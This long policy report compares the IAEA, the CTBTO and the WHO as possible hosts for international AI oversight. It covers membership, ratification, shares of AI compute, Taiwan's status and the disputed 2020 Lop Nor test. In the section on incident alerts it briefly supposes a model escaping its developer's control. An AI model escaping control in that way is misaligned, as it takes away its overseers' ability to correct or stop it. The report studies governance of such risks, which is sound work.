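# The IAEA, the CTBTO and the WHO as possible hosts for AI oversight: who belongs, who has left and who would accept them

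## The three agencies and the AI work proposed for them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions, and the World Health Organization (WHO) warns governments of epidemics. These three international agencies come up in the debate over how states might oversee artificial intelligence (AI) together, because each already does something in its own field that governments may want for AI.

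One option is to give such work to an existing agency instead of founding a new one. As host, the agency would use its own staff, rules and governing body to carry out an AI function, meaning one specific international task such as passing on incident alerts. Success would depend largely on politics, and above all on the AI powers, the states whose companies, computing sites or chip factories the task needs. The United States and China are the most important of these because they hold most of the world's compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

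### The agencies

The IAEA, based in Vienna, dates from 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tries to prevent its use for weapons. To do the latter, it applies safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, but the 35-state Board of Governors makes most political decisions. The Board usually acts by consensus but can also vote, by simple or two-thirds majority, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), in which more than 40 UN bodies survey what their experience offers for AI. The IAEA is autonomous, but it reports to the UN General Assembly and refers breaches of safeguards to the Security Council, which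 has enforcement powers. It employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year.

"The CTBTO" normally means the Preparatory Commission, also in Vienna, set up by the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an organization to monitor the ban, but that organization does not yet exist because the treaty is not in force. The commission has spent three decades building the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories that detect tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive traces. Every signatory has a seat in the commission's plenary, which sets policy and the budget. A secretariat of about 300 people runs the network for roughly $130 million a year. The commission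 cooperates with the UN under a 2000 agreement but is not part of it.

The WHO, in Geneva, is much larger and has a far wider remit. Its Constitution, in force since April 1948, makes it responsible for the health of all peoples. In practice, it advises health ministries, sets standards and coordinates the response to epidemics. As a specialised agency of the UN, it has its own treaty, members and budget, and a formal agreement ties it to the UN. Each member state has one vote in the annual World Health Assembly, and an Executive Board of 34 people prepares the Assembly's decisions and carries them out. The Assembly can also adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time, as it did with the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks. The WHO had about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025 and has shed many since. Its budget for 2026–27 is $4.2 billion.

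### Signing, ratifying and paying

A government signs a treaty to declare that it intends to join. A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's obligations. Ratification is its formal consent to be bound, and usually requires a domestic vote. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force.

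Negotiators choose the conditions for a treaty to enter into force, and their choice can determine whether it ever does. The WHO Constitution needed 26 UN members to join. The IAEA Statute needed 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The test ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 states with nuclear reactors named in its Annex 2, so any one of them can block it indefinitely.

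Each member must pay an assessed contribution, a share of the agency's budget that depends mainly on the size of the member's economy. Members and other donors can also make voluntary contributions, and often decide how these are spent. The penalties for falling into arrears on assessed contributions are mild. An IAEA member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues, unless the General Conference excuses it, and the World Health Assembly may suspend the vote of a member in arrears. Neither agency can force a member to pay, so a large contributor can push an agency into cuts by withholding its dues while remaining a member.

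### Two meanings of "an IAEA for AI"

People in the AI debate cite the IAEA more than any other agency, but "an IAEA for AI" can mean either a new organization that copies features of the IAEA or new work for the existing agency in Vienna. Founders of a new body can choose its members, voting rules and powers, but they have to get governments to agree on all of them. The existing agency already has staff and a headquarters, but it also has a Statute about atomic energy, a sitting Board and old disputes.

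OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, popularized the call for an IAEA for AI. It predicted that efforts to build AI far beyond human ability would need "something like an IAEA", by which it meant "a new organization". Any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute would answer to this international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The paper suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The authority would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

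Three weeks later, in a June 2023 press briefing, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. He liked the model because the IAEA is a solid institution with deep expertise and some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such an agency. In July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls for a "new United Nations entity" and offered the civil aviation agency and the UN's climate science panel as models alongside the IAEA.

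The UN's own studies were less enthusiastic. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination treated the IAEA as a source of practical lessons on how many auditors a system needs, what skills they should have and what happens after a bad audit. It warned that states took decades to agree on nuclear safety and still disagree about AI safety, and that AI systems are scattered and anyone can download some of them. It wanted new AI efforts to build on what the UN system already has, but did not assign the IAEA a role in inspecting AI.

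A month later, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts convened by Guterres, published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body had considered a new agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement but did not recommend one for the time being. It found that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments showed little appetite for an expensive new organization. It named developments that might change its recommendation, such as AI systems that nobody can contain or trace back to a person, company or state. It cited the existing agencies as examples. Governments might share news of AI incidents much as they do through the IAEA on nuclear safety or the WHO on disease, but they would do so in a new policy dialogue on the margins of UN meetings.

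Ryan Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* comes closer to the second idea. Nabil, an analyst at a Washington think tank, opposes a single global AI agency and would rather see existing UN agencies start their own AI initiatives, each within its own field. His clearest example is technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union. He considers an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA a poor fit for a technology that private firms lead, so his paper supports using existing agencies in general but, if anything, argues against having the IAEA inspect data centres.

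Company leaders kept comparing the oversight AI needs to the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke in early 2025 of pairing an international research centre with a monitoring institute like the IAEA. In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. He wanted it to be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, which is not a particular strength of old treaty bodies.

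Later that year the companies' proposals moved away from the UN model. In July Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation, and Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. In September OpenAI asked Washington to lead the work on global standards, which Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described as a coalition. Two days later Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted common standards for testing and a way to verify what models can do, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Neither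 account reports that either man named an agency to do this work. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which a group of states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, was also a new body.

So the best-known endorsements of "an IAEA for AI" do not support giving a larger role to the IAEA, let alone to the CTBTO or the WHO. But governments reluctant to pay for a new organization may well reconsider the existing ones.

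### Three AI functions

The proposals for AI incident alerts are modelled on the WHO's outbreak notices. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing a disease event as a possible international emergency. The WHO also follows up rumours and press reports and asks the government concerned to confirm them. It then informs other governments through a restricted website and, where the public needs to know, publishes a notice. For AI, the event might be a model that escapes its developer's control, or an attack on a power grid that a model helped to carry out. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had a modest version in mind, in which states would voluntarily report incidents that stretched or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. Altman's version also included private reporting channels, which is sensible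 because a company will often learn of an incident before its government does. Alerts don't require foreign inspectors, but they do depend on governments reporting embarrassing events quickly.

**Inspection of large computing sites and training runs.** A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and proposals for checking one are based on the IAEA's safeguards. The operator of a nuclear plant measures its material, the state files an itemised list, and inspectors visit to check the list. Analysts then compare the state's reports, the inspectors' findings and open sources. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools, without arguing for or against "an IAEA for AI". Her counterpart to the nuclear list is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, processors,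 memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rated its feasibility as low for now because it requires a central body that can compel companies to report.

An inventory would show a site's capacity, but inspectors would also need evidence of how it had been used, such as how much compute went into each run and whether any run crossed an agreed threshold. The usual objection to the nuclear comparison, that uranium is scarce and physical while AI is software, applies more to tracking finished models than to inspecting large data centres. Anyone with a copy of a model can move it across a border, while a large data centre stays in place.

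**Continuous monitoring with shared data.** CTBTO stations send readings around the clock to a data centre in Vienna, which processes them and gives all signatories access to both the raw data and the analysis. Governments decide for themselves whether a state has tested a bomb. An AI version might collect readings on power use or chip activity from large computing sites and give every participating state the same figures. However, AI would probably be harder to monitor from abroad. Foreign stations can detect a nuclear explosion without the tester's help because it shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can spot a big data centre, but learning what its chips are computing would probably take instruments on the site, and therefore the host state's consent.

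Some shared monitoring needs no consent. The IAEA runs a database that gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts on nuclear matters twice a day, and analysts remove the errors. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from model releases, patents and hardware shipping records, and she ranks it among the most feasible of the tools. Such a database can only hold public information, so it would supplement readings from inside computing sites, not replace them.

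### Four tests of a host

To be a workable host, an agency must be a good technical match for the task and also pass four political tests.

- **Membership.** The AI powers need to belong to the agency. An inspector has no right of entry in a country that never joined, and an alert system will miss incidents in a country that does not report to it.
- **Legal power.** The founding treaty, or a rule that members adopt under it, must cover the work. Otherwise any reluctant government can turn the agency away on the ground that it is exceeding its mandate, and amending a treaty means another round of ratifications.
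- **Members that stay and pay.** Monitoring is only useful if it continues for years. If a large contributor leaves or withholds its dues, the agency loses money and staff, and may lose access to that country's sites as well.
- **Decisions that are obeyed.** A finding of wrongdoing achieves little if the state concerned ignores it and the other members cannot agree on a response. Governments that expect this outcome also have less reason to accept intrusive checks in the first place.

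## Which AI powers belong to each agency

The United States and China have leading AI developers, large data centres and chip factories. Most other AI powers matter for only one of these, so an agency's membership may suit it to some oversight tasks but not others.

### The states each AI function needs

For incident alerts, the most important members are the home states of the leading developers, because those developers will often hear of an incident first. In a chart by Dror Poleg, last updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Britain's position is ambiguous because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. An alert system also benefits from having many members with no AI industry, because victims may be anywhere. If a model helps someone attack a hospital in Kenya, for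 example, the Kenyan government may report it before the developer does.

Inspectors need the cooperation of the states where the data centres are. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American lead is growing, and the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research (何映辰, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

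China's share of the world's AI compute depends on how it is measured. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about Europe's future, puts China's share at about 11% by electrical power and 5% by performance. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

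An inspectorate would probably start with the biggest sites. As of July 2026 companies were running or building just over 60 giant AI data centres, with a combined capacity equal to about 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026). Three of the top 60 are in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together contain less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It also reports no major publicly known site operating in South Korea. An inspectorate that had every European state as a member, but not the United States, would have very little to inspect.

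The minimum size of site subject to inspection would also affect which members matter. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A rule that covered only sites with at least a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity would exempt Horinger. The United States would be unlikely to agree to a rule that sent inspectors mainly to American sites, so the threshold might have to be low enough to cover many more sites and more countries.

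Shared monitoring needs readings from the same data centres, and it would be far more reliable if it also covered the chip factories, which would change the list of states involved. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* shows that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, had grown to about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. The Netherlands and Japan are China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply*. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) found that new American factories still rely on TSMC, SK Hynix and the Dutch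 machine maker ASML.

A government does not necessarily control the companies or factories in its country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where firms have their headquarters and where they produce. Swiss firms take part in nine of these elements, but production in Switzerland covers only one. Vietnamese firms take part in one, while production in Vietnam covers four. A government can usually let inspectors into a factory on its territory, but it may have no say over a foreign owner's records.

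### The membership table

The table shows the status of thirteen states. For the CTBTO, "ratified" means the state has signed and ratified the test ban treaty. A signatory that has not ratified the treaty still has a seat in the commission.

| State | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Signatory only | Departed in January 2026 |
| China | Member | Signatory only | Member |
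| United Kingdom | Member | Ratified | Member |
| France | Member | Ratified | Member |
| Germany | Member | Ratified | Member |
| Japan | Member | Ratified | Member |
| South Korea | Member | Ratified | Member |
| India | Member | Outside | Member |
| Israel | Member | Signatory only | Member |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | Ratified | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | Member | Outside | Member |
| Russia | Member | Signatory only | Member |
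| Taiwan | Outside since 1971 | Outside | Outside since 1972 |

Of the thirteen AI powers in the table, all but Taiwan belong to the IAEA, which has the most complete membership of the three agencies. Most joined in 1957, according to the IAEA's membership roll (2023), and China followed in 1984. The IAEA's list of states (2026), dated 24 November, still includes China. The Netherlands belongs to all three agencies, so the machine makers' home states pose no membership problem.

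The CTBTO column comes from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026). India, Pakistan, North Korea and Saudi Arabia have not signed the treaty. The United States, China, Russia and Israel all signed in 1996. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, and the other three have never ratified. The CTBTO still certified a station in China in 2025 that detects very low-pitched sound, and revalidated one in the United States that samples the air for radioactive traces. A signatory can therefore take part in shared monitoring without being fully bound by the treaty, although it has made fewer legal commitments to continue.

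The gap left by India and Saudi Arabia is small today but may grow. Europe 2031 lists very large data centre projects announced outside the United States, China and Europe, with a combined capacity of almost 24 gigawatts. India accounts for 5 gigawatts of that and Saudi Arabia for 3.5, so over a third of this planned capacity would be in states that never signed the test ban treaty. Companies may not build all of it, and even if they do, the two countries' 8.5 gigawatts would be just over 2% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 expects worldwide by 2031.

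The WHO had 194 members until the United States and Argentina left in 2026, after each gave notice. China and every other state in the table except Taiwan are still members.

### Shares of states and shares of compute

All three agencies look close to universal if one counts states. The CTBTO's tables list 196 states (the 193 UN members, the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue). Of these, 182 (93%) belong to the IAEA, 187 (95%) have signed the test ban treaty, and 178 (91%) have also ratified it. The WHO's remaining 192 members make up 98%.

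Epoch AI's estimate of where compute has gone since 2022 gives a different ranking:

- **IAEA.** The United States (72%) and China (10%) together give 82%. Nearly all of the other 18% is also in member states, so the total is close to 100%.
- **CTBTO.** The signatories also start from 82%. They add most of the other 18%, but not what is in India, Saudi Arabia or Taiwan. Among states that have ratified the treaty, the total is at most 18%, because neither the United States nor China is one of them.
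- **WHO.** Without the United States, the most its members can hold is China's 10% plus the other 18%, or 28%.

So the WHO's members make up 98% of the world's states but hold at most 28% of its AI compute. Other data give a similar maximum. On the figures for new compute in the first half of 2026, it would be 22%. An older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters of their performance and China at 15%, which would make the maximum about 25%. The departure of the United States reduced the WHO's share of the world's states by half a percentage point and removed most of the world's compute from its membership.

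These figures are close to decisive for inspections. Inspecting more sites in other countries cannot make up for missing the American ones, and an inspectorate run by the WHO would start without access to most of what it was meant to inspect. The IAEA's near-total membership is more useful, but joining the agency does not by itself open any site to inspectors, even a nuclear one, because each state accepts safeguards through a separate agreement. India and Israel, for example, are long-standing members with nuclear sites that the agency does not inspect.

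An alert system depends less on its members' share of the world's computing power. The WHO could still collect reports from 192 states about attacks, fraud or failures that had affected them, and those reports might reveal a problem with an American model before its developer admitted it. But the United States would have no duty to pass on what American companies know, so the WHO would learn of many incidents late, from the victims. The IAEA and the CTBTO have an advantage here because the United States and China still attend their meetings.

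When monitoring is shared, a missing state weakens the scheme beyond its own sites. If the data are meant to assure the United States and China that the other is not racing ahead, data from only one of them would reassure neither. The CTBTO's current membership is adequate for this, since both countries have seats and host stations. However, monitoring a data centre in the United States would be much less useful if nobody could tell how many chips had left the factory, so the scheme would also need to cover Taiwan, where chips are made.

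### Taiwan

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, belonged to both the IAEA and the WHO while its government held China's seat at the UN. In October 1971 the General Assembly gave that seat to the People's Republic of China. The IAEA and the WHO have separate memberships and could have decided otherwise, but both followed the General Assembly. The IAEA's Board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China in December 1971, and the World Health Assembly did the same in May 1972. Beijing did not join the IAEA until 1984, so for twelve years neither government was a member of the agency.

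IAEA inspections in Taiwan continued without interruption after it lost its seat. Taiwan had already accepted safeguards, and in December 1971 it concluded an agreement with the IAEA and the United States that kept them in place. The agency describes its relations with Taiwan's authorities as non-governmental and lists the island in its reports as "Taiwan, China", which lets Beijing tolerate the arrangement. In the late 1990s Taiwan also accepted the agency's newer and more intrusive checks without becoming a member. It closed its last operating power reactor in May 2025, but inspectors still have to account for the fuel.

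The arrangement worked in large part because the United States supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and much of its security. Taiwan began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s and bought a research reactor from Canada that could make plutonium for it. In 1988, after a senior official of the nuclear institute defected with evidence of the programme, the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Inspectors had access to the site, but American pressure ended the programme.

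Taiwan has done worse at the WHO. From 2009 to 2016, when its government was mostly on good terms with Beijing, it attended the World Health Assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei". Tsai Ing-wen, whose party rejects Beijing's claim to the island, became president in May 2016, and Taiwan has not been invited since 2017. Friendly governments keep proposing its return, but the Assembly declines to put the question on its agenda.

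This exclusion mattered on 31 December 2019, when Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO to ask about cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. Taiwan later complained that the WHO had not passed its message on to other governments. The WHO replied that the email had asked for information and had not warned that the disease was spreading between people. Whichever account is fairer, Taiwan was reporting from outside and had no seat from which to press the matter.

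The test ban treaty is open only to states, and the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the list of signatures, treats Taiwan as part of China. The CTBTO's tables do not mention Taiwan. Monitoring stations elsewhere would still detect a nuclear test on the island, but they would not detect chip production.

Without Taiwan's participation, a host would lose the best place to start counting advanced AI chips. Nearly all of them are packaged there, a step that joins processor and memory into a finished part. Inspectors could use a record made at that point as the starting total for every data centre inventory, much as nuclear inspectors begin with a state's declared stock. If 100,000 chips left the factory and members could account for only 90,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 10,000.

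There are weaker substitutes. Epoch AI made its national estimates from outside, using customs records and the fact that the chips come from one place. The same method can expose suspicious flows. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern that fits the smuggling of $3 billion worth of chips. But trade statistics only record shipments, so an inspector can't use them to find out which chip is in which building. Chip designers have better records. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and the company knows who its direct customers are. But Nvidia is American, so relying on its records would make the host even more dependent on the US government.

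It seems legally possible to adapt the 1971 arrangement to chips, with Taiwan accepting inspectors as a non-member and the United States acting as the third party. The politics would be harder. Beijing had good reason to tolerate inspections that kept Taiwan from building a bomb, but it would have much less reason to tolerate a count of advanced chips, which would help Washington enforce export controls aimed at China. Taiwan might well hesitate to send TSMC's production figures to an agency where Chinese officials have a seat and Taiwanese officials do not. Still, the IAEA has decades of experience working with Taiwan without recognizing it as a state, while neither the CTBTO nor the WHO has inspected anything there on such terms.

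### AI companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. None of them can join the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO, because membership is for states. The IAEA's Statute rests on "the sovereign equality of all its members". The WHO lets some industry associations and charities attend its meetings, but they cannot vote.

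An agency's rules reach a company only through a government. In nuclear safeguards, the state uses its own law to make plant operators measure and report their material. An agency overseeing AI would need states to have similar laws for developers, and most countries have few. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that AI governance is still largely voluntary and takes place mainly inside companies. A government could agree to report every serious incident within 24 hours but lack the legal power to make developers disclose incidents to it.

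Companies own and rent compute across borders, which also makes the membership figures harder to interpret. The Emirati firm G42, for example, is to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. The United Arab Emirates belongs to all three agencies, so in principle even the WHO could run inspections there with the Emirati government's consent. But the site depends on chips that need American export licences, and the United States could grant those licences on condition that foreign inspectors stay out. Chinese developers also rent compute in data centres outside China. Inspectors might therefore find a Chinese training run on American-owned machines in a third country, and all three governments could claim a say over what the inspectors were allowed to record.

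Companies can still cooperate with an agency that their government has left. An American developer could voluntarily send incident reports to the WHO unless the US government forbade it, and a cloud provider could invite inspectors into a data centre by contract. Such promises would be quicker to make than a treaty but easy to drop, and a company would be most tempted to drop them when it had something embarrassing to report.

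## The CTBTO and a treaty not in force

The CTBTO has the members and technical experience for shared monitoring of AI, but its treaty has never taken effect. This limits both what the agency can do when governments disagree about its readings and what new work it could lawfully take on.

### Why 44 states must ratify

Under Article XIV, the test ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in Annex 2 have ratified it. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but Tonga is not in Annex 2, so the treaty came no closer to entering into force.

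The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations in Geneva in 1996 and had power or research reactors on the IAEA's lists. The negotiators chose this criterion to include India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out, and it also covered 41 other states. All three had stayed out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which only five states may have nuclear weapons. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while these non-members remained free to test. The United States would have accepted a looser rule but agreed to this one.

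The drawback was that every state on the list had a veto, including many that nobody suspected of wanting a bomb. Colombia did not ratify the treaty until 2008 and Indonesia not until 2012, according to the CTBTO.

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since the 1950s, but it opposed this treaty. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it complained that they could go on improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. It also objected to Article XIV, which made the whole treaty depend on India's ratification. India had announced in June 1996 that it would not sign, and it saw the rule as an attempt to pressure it over a sovereign decision. In August it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed no consensus and adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. Less than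 two years later India tested several nuclear devices, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Neither country has joined the treaty, and the ratification rule has kept it from entering into force.

Article XIV lets the states that have ratified the treaty meet periodically to look for ways to speed up its entry into force, but they cannot waive the requirement for the missing ratifications. The Philippines and Sweden led the fourteenth of these conferences in 2025, and it ended with another appeal to the states that still need to ratify.

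Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. The United States and China would each have little reason to accept limits that did not bind the other, so each might insist on a rule that requires the other to ratify before the treaty takes effect. A rule that required only those two to ratify, instead of 44 states, would create two vetoes and still cover about four fifths of the world's AI compute.

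### The nine missing states

Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. Of the other nine, six have signed (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three have not (India, Pakistan and North Korea), according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026).

Several of them are waiting for one another. China says it supports the treaty, but few analysts expect it to ratify before the United States does. Russia has explicitly tied its position to Washington's. Egypt has long declined to ratify because Israel remains outside the NPT. Israel worries about Iran and about neighbours using inspections to harass it, and Iran is unlikely to ratify before Israel does. Pakistan's policy largely follows India's. North Korea is a separate case, as the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

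American ratification would therefore remove an excuse for at least two other states not to ratify, but it would not be enough to bring the treaty into force. That would still require settling the disputes in the Middle East and South Asia and persuading North Korea to give up testing permanently.

### Setbacks since 1999

President Bill Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, on the day it opened for signature. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Approval required 67 votes. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they still worked. No president since has brought the treaty to another vote.

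Russia's parliament withdrew the country's ratification in 2023. Russian officials wanted to restore "strategic parity" with the United States, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025), a paper by arms control experts who want to preserve the treaty. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that Russia kept its signature and the national laws that implement the treaty. It also kept its monitoring stations, so the CTBTO went on receiving their data. The withdrawal raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine.

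On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and it was unclear whether he wanted one now. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of system tests without a nuclear explosion, as IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) reported. Vladimir Putin nevertheless told Russian officials to draft proposals for a possible test. Ten months later the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still described renewed testing as a danger to avert.

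That autumn the United States also voted against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty for the first time. It had abstained during Trump's first term and voted in favor in other years. The vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee was 172 to 1 with four abstentions, according to the official UN record, though IPS reported 168 to 1 with three. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 176 to 1 with three abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United States explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for the treaty to enter into force.

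The word "currently" has some legal importance because a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose ends once the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has not done so, and it keeps its signature and its seat in Vienna.

The committee vote also shows that states can support a resolution without acting on it. Six of the nine states holding up the treaty (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Russia) voted for a call for it to enter into force. Governments might likewise vote at the UN for an AI agency and then not ratify the treaty creating it.

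The next chance to show support for the treaty came at the NPT review conference, held every five years, in New York. It ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). The conference failed over a paragraph about Iran's breaches of its NPT obligations, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) explains, and not over the test ban. When the conference president then asked for agreement at least on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

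The unadopted draft included a paragraph supporting the test ban, the CTBTO's monitoring system and a continued halt to testing. Delegates had insisted on that paragraph despite American opposition, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*. But IPS (2026) found only a few references to the treaty in the draft.

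### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The alleged site is Lop Nor, in the desert of western China, where China tested its weapons until 1996. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the State Department had voiced concern about activity there in 2019, but this was its first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

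He alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences on how much this can reduce an explosion's apparent yield. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, was by a factor of 70. In hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nor, the factor would probably be 20 to 40, according to the report. An explosion of 300 tons there would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

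Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day. In the first of two statements, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. The network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd added that the treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but that governments can use them only once it is in force.

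China quoted this statement in its defence. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The statement did not prove the accusation groundless, because the network can reliably identify only explosions above 500 tonnes and cannot rule out a much smaller one.

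On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said at a Washington think tank that the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. In its second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd concluded that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. The coordinates he gave for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, although location estimates are often rough for such weak signals.

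Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, reported a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the alleged time. The ground had moved more by compression than by shearing, which can indicate an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in recordings from a single good station, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. On 23 February Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" that did not fit an earthquake or mining. He acknowledged that some governments might not trust American assessments and said he believed more information would follow.

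The public evidence is inconclusive. The American account is plausible because decoupling would produce a weak signal of this kind, but so would a small earthquake. Liang notes that DiNanno brought up Trump's testing announcement immediately before he turned to China. That gives some support to the Chinese complaint about American motives, but it has no bearing on what happened underground in 2020. China denied the charge without explaining the two seismic events.

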